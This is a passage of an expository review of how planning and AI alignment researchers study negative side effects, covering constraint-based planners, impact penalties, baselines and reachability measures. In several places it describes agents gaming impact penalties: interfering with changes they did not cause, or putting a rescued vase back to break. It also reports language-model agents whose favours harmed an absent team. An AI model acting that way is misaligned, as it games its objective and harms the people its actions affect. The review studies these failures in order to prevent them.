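# How the planning and alignment communities study side effects: assumptions, disagreements and shared ideas

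## The side-effects problem and the two communities that study it

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change caused by an agent's actions that its stated goal does not include. The agent may be a robot, a program that manages files, or any other system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Many side effects are harmless, but an agent can cause harmful ones even while doing its assigned task well.

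*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example of a side effect, a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The robot is working correctly, but its objective doesn't include the vase, so breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The paper warns that an objective covering one part of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent optimising it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

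Two research communities work on this problem. Researchers in automated planning and multi-agent systems (the planning community) mostly trace such accidents to gaps in the agent's model of the world and look for ways for people to help fill them. Researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend (the alignment community) mostly add a general penalty for changing the world. The two communities disagree about what the agent can know before it acts and how much people have to tell it, and they have agents of different capability in mind.

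### Why a penalty for the vase is not enough

A designer can protect the vase by subtracting reward for breaking it, but the same robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption in advance.

They gave two reasons for seeking a general answer instead. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might transfer to the other. Second, they expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want, and a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. Much of the later work relies on this second argument. It is an empirical claim about the places where agents operate, and it is more convincing for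 a tidy office than for one that has just flooded, where people would welcome many changes.

Amodei and colleagues' possible remedies included a penalty on change itself, now usually called an impact regularizer. They also considered penalising influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence was empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, which is roughly how precisely the agent can control what happens. But they showed that this measure was unsuitable without changes. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, while a bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives it the maximum. Penalising empowerment might even lead an agent to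 destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". An agent that understood the interests of everyone around it would not need a rule against change as such, though the paper described practical systems of this kind as a long way off. It also suggested leaving the agent uncertain about its reward function, with a prior belief that random changes are more often bad than good. The paper presented all these ideas as preliminary and tested none of them.

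### Models, goals and facts

Most work on side effects uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The problem in the vase example is that r takes the same values whether the vase is whole or broken.

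Part of the planning community uses an older and plainer language, STRIPS, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, developed for robots that rearrange objects. A state is a set of facts that are true at that moment. A fact that can be true in one state and false in another is a fluent. Each action has a precondition list (what must hold before it), an add list (what becomes true) and a delete list (what stops being true). If s is the current state and the preconditions of action a hold, the next state is

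(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

A fluent that is on neither list keeps its value, which is called the frame assumption. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where all the goal's fluents are true.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, uses fluents to define side effects exactly. A fluent is a side effect of a plan if it is false at the start and true at the end, or the reverse, and does not appear in the goal. The definition is deliberately neutral. A negative side effect (NSE) is one that the user or someone else affected does not want, and people can disagree about which side effects are negative. For example, if a robot's plan leaves a screwdriver in its possession, that may suit the robot but hamper everyone else who needs the screwdriver.

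Some unwelcome changes are also necessary for the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot can avoid the vase, while it has to break the eggs. A ban on all irreversible acts would therefore prevent it from making the omelette.

The two literatures sometimes use the term differently. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects", which restricts them to harms that the agent's model leaves out. The fluent definition has no such restriction and covers changes that the agent predicts correctly. A companion position paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith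 and Muise), counts any change in the real world that the goal did not prescribe, whether or not the model predicts it. This sense is the most useful for a comparison because it covers what both communities worry about.

### The frame problem is a different problem

Papers on side effects often mention the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) restated it as the problem of avoiding "having to state all the fluents that don't change" when describing what an action does.

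The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. Classical logic yields only the position, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but M actions and N properties then need almost M × N extra rules, which is close to 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties.

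Nilsson and Fikes adopted a convention to avoid listing everything an action leaves unchanged. They specified only what the action changes and assumed that the rest stays the same. Logicians later found more general solutions, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

That solution to the frame problem lets an agent represent what an action leaves unchanged, but it doesn't solve the side-effects problem, which is how to give the agent a reason to avoid changing things. A STRIPS robot may correctly predict that pushing a box across a rug will make the rug dirty. If its goal is only about the box, it will still push the box across the rug when that is the most efficient plan.

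Amodei and colleagues suggested a link between the side-effects problem and the frame problem in a footnote, as an intuition. Krakovna and colleagues called the two problems related, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, called side-effect avoidance "a version of the 'frame problem'", reasoning that each action can have many effects and designers cannot practically penalise all the bad ones. In both problems, people hope to replace an endless list with a default. The default in the frame problem is a mostly true description of the world, that things stay as they are unless an action changes them. The default for side effects is a preference for leaving things as they are unless the task requires otherwise, and an agent has that preference only if somebody builds it in.

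One difficulty does carry over, which is that whether an action changes much or little depends on which properties one counts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so that flicking the switch changes an astronomical number of facts. Amodei and colleagues found the same problem with a spinning fan, which is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state and measures distance.

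### A box, a door and a rug

A small example is enough to compare most of the proposals. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a robot that pushes a box from one place to another as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way. In a version with numbers added, the robot must push the box to a door. The straight route costs 10 and crosses the rug, permanently soiling it. A detour costs 14 and leaves the rug clean. Any other change to the room can be undone.

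A robot that minimises cost takes the straight route across the rug, whether the problem is modelled as an MDP or in STRIPS. Keeping the rug clean adds 4 to the cost, so any method that sends the robot round the rug must give a clean rug a weight of more than 4. The stain is the only permanent change, so it is the only change that a method based on irreversible harm reacts to. The robot's final position is strictly speaking a side effect too, but the robot can drive back.

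The people who use the room should decide whether the detour is worth it. Saisubramanian and colleagues pointed out that if avoiding the rug took ten times as long, the user might prefer some dirt on it. Here the detour takes 40% longer, and reasonable owners could choose either route.

The robot can overlook damage to the rug in two ways. Its model may be incomplete, with no fact about the rug or no record that pushing a box over it leaves a stain, so the robot cannot predict the damage. Or its objective may be underspecified, because the model predicts the stain but the goal does not mention it. The owner sees the same dirty rug either way, but better instructions about rugs would not help a robot that cannot represent one.

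### Telling the communities apart

Three rough signs separate the communities: where people publish, which formalism they use, and what they say they are worried about.

Planning researchers publish mainly at the conferences ICAPS (automated planning and scheduling), AAMAS (autonomous agents and multi-agent systems), AAAI and IJCAI (both general AI), and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR). Alignment researchers favour machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, safety workshops and the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. A paper's venue does not always show which community it came from. For example, Krakovna and colleagues, all at the AI company DeepMind, presented their penalty at a safety workshop held alongside IJCAI.

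The formalism a paper uses only partly indicates which community it comes from. A paper that uses STRIPS almost certainly comes from the planning community, but both communities use MDPs. Planning papers tend to start from an explicit model that is good enough for the task, and to keep the task and the side effects as separate objectives. Alignment papers more often train an agent by trial and error on a single objective, the task reward minus a penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the typical alignment approach as choosing a baseline, often the outcome if the agent did nothing, and penalising departures from it.

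The two communities differ most in their stated motives. Saisubramanian and colleagues considered only harms that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic or prohibitive". On the Alignment Forum, Schimpf and Fluri's *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* introduced negative side effects as one class of threat that misaligned artificial general intelligence poses to humanity. Much of the work falls between these positions. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussion of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative, and preferred to focus on practical accidents. Turner and colleagues listed broken equipment, content recommenders that radicalise their users, and future AI systems that change the world for the worse together as examples.

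Some people belong to both communities, so the labels "planning" and "alignment" fit papers better than they fit people. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise are planning researchers who took the problem from the AI safety literature and urged their own field to work on it. They wanted planning to have safety benchmarks like the ones Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built for learning agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The communities also overlap in their institutions. Turner and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper at Oregon State University, where Saisubramanian was working by 2022.

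### Dates and names

- 1994: Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, on planners that avoid harm.
- 2016: Amodei and colleagues.
- 2017: Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein; Leike and colleagues.
- 2018: Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh; Krakovna and colleagues.
- 2020: Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli; Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*.
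- 2021: Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.
- 2022: Klassen and colleagues, at AAAI and at an ICAPS workshop; Saisubramanian and colleagues, in JAIR.
- 2024: Rustagi and Saisubramanian, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*.
- 2025: *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*.
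- May 2026: *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.
- October 2026: *The Helpful Agent Problem*, on language-model agents.
- November 2026: *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, which discusses work from both communities.

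## The planning view that side effects come from an incomplete model

Planning researchers studied harmful side effects 22 years before Amodei and colleagues did. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could obey a rule like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They described two possible accidents. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, some tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape.

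Weld and Etzioni did not yet blame side effects on an incomplete model. They assumed, as is usual in classical planning, that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects its description lists. Their disk-cleaning agent can therefore predict that it will destroy a file, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid this. Dropping these assumptions led later planning researchers to blame an incomplete model.

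### Two constraints: dont-disturb and restore

A designer could use a utility function over all states of the world to tell the agent what to care about. Weld and Etzioni avoided this because the agent would then have to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They wanted an agent that would accept any plan that reached the goal without breaking a rule, and they defined two kinds of rule.

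The constraint dont-disturb(C) tells the agent never to newly violate a condition C. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step j and every way θ of filling in C's variables with particular objects,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means "entails". Anything that met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that it finds. If C says that all of Gore's files are unreadable to others, and one of them is already readable, the agent can ignore that file but must not expose another.

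This wording also keeps the rules from contradicting each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. A user can even protect both a condition and its opposite, which forbids the agent to change the condition. By contrast, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of standard behavioural constraints is consistent.

The constraint restore(C) is weaker. The agent may violate C along the way, provided that it leaves C as it found it at the end. If Wₙ describes the world after the last action and G is the user's goal, the requirement is

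if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, but it must compress them again afterwards. The final clause makes an exception when the goal contradicts the condition, such as when the user asks for an uncompressed file.

Dont-disturb has the highest priority, followed by the user's goal and then restore. An agent that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files should refuse the request. But if the agent can do a job only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should still do the job.

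### How the planner tests each action

Suppose the user wants every file to be either on tape or still on the disk:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The planner builds its plan by adding actions one at a time. Before adding an action, it runs a test to find when each of the action's effects would break each constraint. For example, an effect that makes P false breaks the constraint "P or Q" exactly when Q is also false, so the test returns ¬Q. The test returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never does.

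To free disk space, the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. The deletion makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, and the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means that the deletion breaks the constraint if the paper is not on tape. Whenever the test returns anything other than "false", the planner must make one of four repairs:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it. This fails here because paper.tex exists at the start.
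- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition S, the planner can add the action together with a subgoal that S be false when the action runs. This fails too, because deleting a file removes it unconditionally.
- Evade: the planner can add a subgoal that makes the condition returned by the test false. Here, it copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
- Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

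The agent therefore either archives the paper first or finds the space elsewhere.

Each call to the test takes time O(ec), where e is the number of facts that the action's effects make true or false, and c is the length of the constraint in a standard logical form. The repairs are also fast. For instance, refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how many plans the planner would go through. Refusing actions may speed up planning by leaving fewer options to search, but it may also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stop.

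The planner handles restore in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring tidiness, and then adds a clean-up goal for each condition that the plan upsets. If it can't find a way to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops it and tries the next.

### What the 1994 method could not do

The first phase of the two-phase method may choose an action that does permanent damage even when another action would achieve the goal without it, and the second phase cannot then repair the damage. Under restore(clean(rug)), for example, the robot with the box may choose the straight route in the first phase and discover in the second that it cannot remove the stain, even though the detour would have kept the rug clean. Weld and Etzioni could have let the planner revise its first choice, but that might have meant searching every way of reaching the goal. The failure did not arise in the cases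 they investigated, and they thought this was partly because most actions in kitchens and file systems are easy to reverse.

Under dont-disturb(clean(rug)), the robot would take the detour whether it cost 14 or 1,400, and if there were no detour it would refuse to move the box. Neither constraint can express that a clean rug is worth some extra effort but not an unlimited amount. Weld and Etzioni left such trade-offs as an open question. They saw a similar difficulty in specifying how much of a resource to use, such as the number of eggs in an omelette. Telling the agent to use as few as possible might again force it to examine every plan.

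They also considered agents that would clean up after other people or stop them from causing harm, and predicted that users would find this extremely annoying. Their agent did not model other users' goals, so it might tidy up while someone was still working. Klassen and colleagues later built a planner that takes other agents' goals into account.

Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Their test checks only the effects listed in an action's description. If the description of pushing a box leaves out the stain, the frame assumption leads the planner to predict that the rug will stay clean. The test then detects no violation, and the planner accepts a plan that ruins the rug despite an explicit order to protect it.

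### Why designers cannot complete the model

Weld and Etzioni required every action description to list all the changes the action makes. In a talk on robust AI, Dietterich (2017) explained that nobody can list all of an action's implicit consequences in the real world (the ramification problem) or everything that must hold for the action to work (the qualification problem). He added that designers should not try to model everything anyway, because a learned model's error rate rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of data. A designer with little data should therefore deliberately oversimplify. His article *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* used the term "unknown unknowns" for the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture.

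Thirty years after the disk-cleaning example, Weld was still concerned with similar accidents. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, which he co-wrote with Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), warned that an agent able to run code can corrupt files or overwrite family photos. These agents run on generative models, without a hand-written list of each action's effects. The paper noted that nobody could perfectly anticipate the behaviour of one of them, the software-engineering agent Devin.

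The fullest statement of the modern planning view is a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. The survey gives three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects: they are hard to identify in advance, the agent may work in a different environment from the one where its designers trained and tested it, and preferences vary between individuals and cultures. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and became caught in it. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product was used in Asia. In Florida, another robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

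In their 2022 journal paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues formalized this dependence on places and people. The agent plans with its own MDP, ⟨S̃, Ã, T̃, R̃⟩, which covers only its task. A separate function N(ζ, E) gives the probability of a negative side effect when the agent follows a sequence of states and actions ζ in environment E. The penalty for that side effect also depends on θ, the user's tolerance. A designer does not know every future customer's home or tolerance, so cannot specify these functions accurately in advance.

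The survey's evidence that harms come to light after deployment is mostly individual incidents. These show that designers miss some side effects, but not what share they miss, and its authors accepted that developers can catch others before release. They set up a public repository to gather more cases because most research still relied on toy problems. They classified side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether the effect always follows from the same conditions), observability (how far the agent can detect the effect) and exclusivity (whether the effect prevents the agent from completing its task).

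### Keeping the model that works

If a product already in use causes a side effect, its makers could redesign its reward function. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues advised against this for most harms. A new reward function may make the agent worse at its task or introduce new risks, so the makers would have to test everything again, probably with the product out of service. The researchers accepted these drawbacks for safety-critical faults, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals. For lesser harms, such as splashing pedestrians, they recommended keeping the tested model and adding a penalty for the side effect.

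The journal paper's version of this repair leaves the agent's MDP unchanged and adds a second reward function for side effects. The agent learns this function from human feedback or exploration, then reduces side effects while keeping the loss on its task within a permitted limit, called the slack. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) continued this work with several kinds of feedback.

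Because the two functions are separate, an update cannot corrupt what the agent has already learned about its task. The functions also don't need a common unit, so one can measure the time taken to push a box and the other the cost of cleaning a rug. The task has priority over side effects here, whereas a don't-disturb constraint overrides the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledged that their ordering might have to change for safety-critical harms.

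This repair works only if the agent can represent whatever causes the harm. In the feedback experiments, the box-pushing robot's state included the type of surface underneath it, so the robot could learn that pushing a box over certain surfaces was bad. Without that feature, it could not have applied a lesson about one rug to another. When the agent's representation lacks the necessary features, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggested that people change the environment instead, for example by putting a protective sheet over the rug.

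### Is ignorance a form of misalignment?

The survey separated side effects from value misalignment, in which an agent's objective conflicts with human values. It accepted that misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects, but argued that an agent can also cause them while pursuing a goal its user endorses. Its example was a group of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. According to BloombergQuint's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow*, the electric cars, which NuTonomy was testing, were too quiet to bother the birds. Engineers solved the problem by programming the cars to creep forward and startle them. The users wanted a car that avoids obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that a gull will move if a car edges towards it.

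Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly argued that a negative side effect the agent cannot avoid can occur without a value alignment problem. For example, if every road to the destination has puddles, the car may have to splash somebody, and a user who understands this may accept it.

The distinction is useful to an engineer who has to decide whether to give an agent more information or reconsider its objective. But the seagull example is unusual because the side effect stops the car from doing its own job, and the journal paper excludes side effects of that kind. The puddle example is more typical, and the survey attributes it to a model that did not account for "the undesirability of splashing water on pedestrians". Undesirability depends on what people want, which an MDP records in its reward function. Similarly, in the box-pushing experiments, the robot's state included the surface type,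 and the robot had to learn the penalty. In this usage, an "incomplete model" can mean either that the agent fails to predict a stain or that it has no reason to avoid one.

Many alignment researchers would call an agent's lack of a reason to avoid side effects misalignment. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) had already defined an AI as misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, and they included side effects. By this definition, ignorance of what people want is an alignment failure even if the designer was not careless. They considered such failures "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", much like gaps in contracts. A contract to carry boxes may not mention a vase in the worker's path, but a human worker will still walk around it, because law and custom supply the missing term. They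 thought that writing all these norms into a robot was as impossible as writing a complete contract, and proposed building AI that could consult the norms as people do.

The two sides also differ on whose wishes count. The survey compared the agent's objective with the user's goals, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield included everyone affected by the agent's behaviour. If a passenger in a hurry is happy for the car to splash pedestrians to save time, the car is aligned by the survey's standard but misaligned by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's.

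*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how harmful an omission can become under strong optimisation. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the agent's reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four values, and the squares of those values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, an agent rewarded equally for revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, which gives a total utility of about 14.1.

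Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation converges, it drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. They also gave conditions under which the final utility falls below any chosen level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Their result fits the rug example, because damaging the rug saves the robot time, but it fits the seagull example poorly, because the cars gained nothing by waiting.

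Other alignment researchers use a narrower definition that partly agrees with the planning view. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned AI may still cause a bad side effect because it doesn't foresee the effect or doesn't know that the effect is bad. Christiano counted both as failures of knowledge rather than of alignment, because he used "alignment" to describe the AI's motives. He thought the broader definition was defensible, but preferred to exclude problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

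Even on Christiano's definition, a lack of knowledge does not explain every side effect. An assistant who is trying to help will change route after learning that the owner hates stains, but a planner rewarded only for speed will keep crossing the rug until someone changes its objective. We can therefore roughly test whether an agent lacked information or a reason to avoid the harm by telling it about the harm and seeing whether it changes its behavior.

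*The Helpful Agent Problem* reports an experiment of roughly this kind with language-model agents, whose favours sometimes harmed an absent team. When an automatic check identified the code that had broken later tests, the rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. Less precise feedback, which listed all recently edited files when there were errors, reduced the rate of harmful favours to 25.5%. A penalty for harmful favours also made the agents safer, but partly because they cooperated less. The results suggest that missing information caused much of the harm, which fits the planning view, though nearly half of the harm remained with the more precise feedback.

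Some researchers treat mistaken models as part of the alignment problem. *Goal Alignment* (2023) argues that what users ask for depends on what they believe about the agent, and that false beliefs can lead them to set goals with unexpected results. The agent therefore has to work out how the user's beliefs differ from its own model. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives a three-state example in which a user is confused about some buttons. No reward function that this user would accept as correct can lead the agent to the outcome the user wants. Specifying the reward more carefully would not help, because the user's mistake is about the buttons.

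## The alignment view that impact itself should be penalised

A robot that can predict it will stain a rug still needs an incentive to avoid doing so. Weld and Etzioni relied on the user to name the conditions worth protecting, and Saisubramanian and colleagues had the robot learn a penalty from feedback. Alignment researchers have mostly looked for a single penalty that covers rugs, vases and everything else, reducing the agent's reward according to how much it changes the world.

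### The case for a general penalty

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) divides a reward function into a task part and an environment part. Designers find the task part relatively easy to specify, because the task is what they built the agent for. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, which nobody can list in full. Since people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for a complete list.

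A designer who sees an agent behave badly can penalise that behaviour and retrain the agent. But as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, this doesn't prevent side effects that the designer has neither foreseen nor observed. They expected such patches to fail more often as AI systems got better at exploiting gaps. They argued that without a general method for avoiding side effects, people could use AI only in narrow domains where a designer can list everything the agent should not do.

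In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave a reason for penalising impact that depends less on the world being in good order. Designers can correct a reward function after a mistake, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that goal down yet.

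People may also find it easier to agree about impact than about values. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggested that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland had a high impact, even though they would disagree about whether it was good. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, the agent can use the highest estimate. That may make the agent less useful, but Naiff and Goel thought overestimating an impact was more tolerable than being wrong about what people value.

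### The common formula

A penalty on all change also falls on the changes that the task requires. The usual solution is to let the task reward pay for them:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation(current state, baseline).

The agent receives this amount at each step. The task reward is whatever the designer specified, and the baseline is the state the agent's effect is measured against. The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The scale λ, which some papers write as β or μ, sets how much task reward the agent must gain to justify one unit of deviation. It also converts between the units of deviation and task reward if they differ.

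Suppose breaking a vase and breaking the eggs for an omelette each count as a deviation of 1, and λ is 5, so each carries a penalty of 5. If a shortcut through the vase earns 2 more than going round it, the robot goes round. If making the omelette earns 50, the robot breaks the eggs. The formula therefore permits necessary damage without a list of exceptions. But because it only compares reward with penalty, the robot would also break the vase if the shortcut earned 6 more, even though the task did not require it.

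### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if only the agent changes the environment, but otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a robot in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the restaurant cannot be returned to its starting state, and the robot's penalty rises. The robot can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which an agent obstructs changes it did not cause to lower its penalty.

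A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein imagined a world where nobody had switched the AI on. Later researchers usually simulate an agent that takes a "no-op" (an action that does nothing) at every step. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline creates a different problem. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a vase is heading for the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the robot can be penalised at every later step because the vase is intact. The robot may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes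 its own earlier effects in this way.

Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. The robot is penalised once for lifting the vase, when it does so. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe and adds no penalty, while putting it back would add a new one.

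The simplest version of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline also includes the breakage. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, simulations of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the state after a no-op. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot is penalised for the damage when it lets go.

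Rollouts still give the agent no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gave the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, strangers may enter the house. Any penalty for this applies when the agent opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the effects of leaving the door open, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out. In another example, a car accelerates towards a red light and a pedestrian. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and the penalty may even discourage braking. Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

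Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case people want it. Krakovna distinguished the two cases by whether the effect is part of the objective. The rescue is the conveyor-belt robot's objective, so the robot should not undo it, whereas the shopper opened the door only to get out. The stepwise baseline discourages undoing in both cases, while the baseline of inaction from the start encourages it in both. Krakovna preferred inaction from the start, combined with a task reward that the agent receives in every state where the vase is intact, so that breaking the vase would forfeit reward. If the designer can't write such a reward, the agent could restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time it receives task reward.

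### Relative reachability

The deviation measure has to ignore most changes, because every action rearranges atoms. A measure based on displaced mass would give absurd results. Naiff and Goel described an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. By that measure, the death of every human being would be trivial compared with the shift in orbits. The best-known measures are instead based on what the agent can still bring about.

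Define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣ^N],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is below 1, distant states count as less reachable. If γᵣ equals 1, there is no discounting, and R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. In a world without chance, that is 1 for a reachable state and 0 for any other.

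Earlier work on safe exploration had asked whether an agent could still return to its starting state. As a penalty, this gives the unreachability measure, 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so measured against the starting state, breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to correct this. It averages the loss of reachability over all states x in the set of states S:

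d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The maximum with zero means that only lost options count. An agent that makes new states reachable pays nothing for them.

In the rug example, the straight route costs 10 and the clean detour costs 14. Use relative reachability without discounting, and the stepwise baseline. Every arrangement of the robot and the box exists in two versions, one with a clean rug and one with a soiled rug. Before the stain, the robot can reach all of these states. Afterwards it can reach only the half with a soiled rug, so the deviation is 1/2. One step later the baseline has a soiled rug as well, and the deviation returns to 0. The robot therefore pays λ/2 once, and the total cost of the straight route is 10 + λ/2. The detour permanently changes nothing and still costs 14. It is cheaper when

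10 + λ/2 > 14, that is, when λ > 8.

If the baseline were the starting state, the robot would incur a penalty of λ/2 at every step after the stain. If ten such steps remained, any λ above 0.8 would make it go round the rug. A designer who changes the baseline may therefore have to choose λ again.

The formula has a drawback when there are two rugs. Soiling the first rug removes half of the states, and soiling the second removes half of the remainder, so the second stain adds a deviation of only 1/4. A third would add 1/8. The robot would need a λ above 16 to make the same detour for the second rug. The relative reachability penalty is larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, but each further vase adds half as much as the last, and the total never exceeds 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, which could reduce this effect, but somebody would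 have to supply the weights.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the question of which states an agent can reach with the question of how well it could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions r₁, …, rₙ. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could earn under rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. The penalty compares this with the no-op ∅:

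penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

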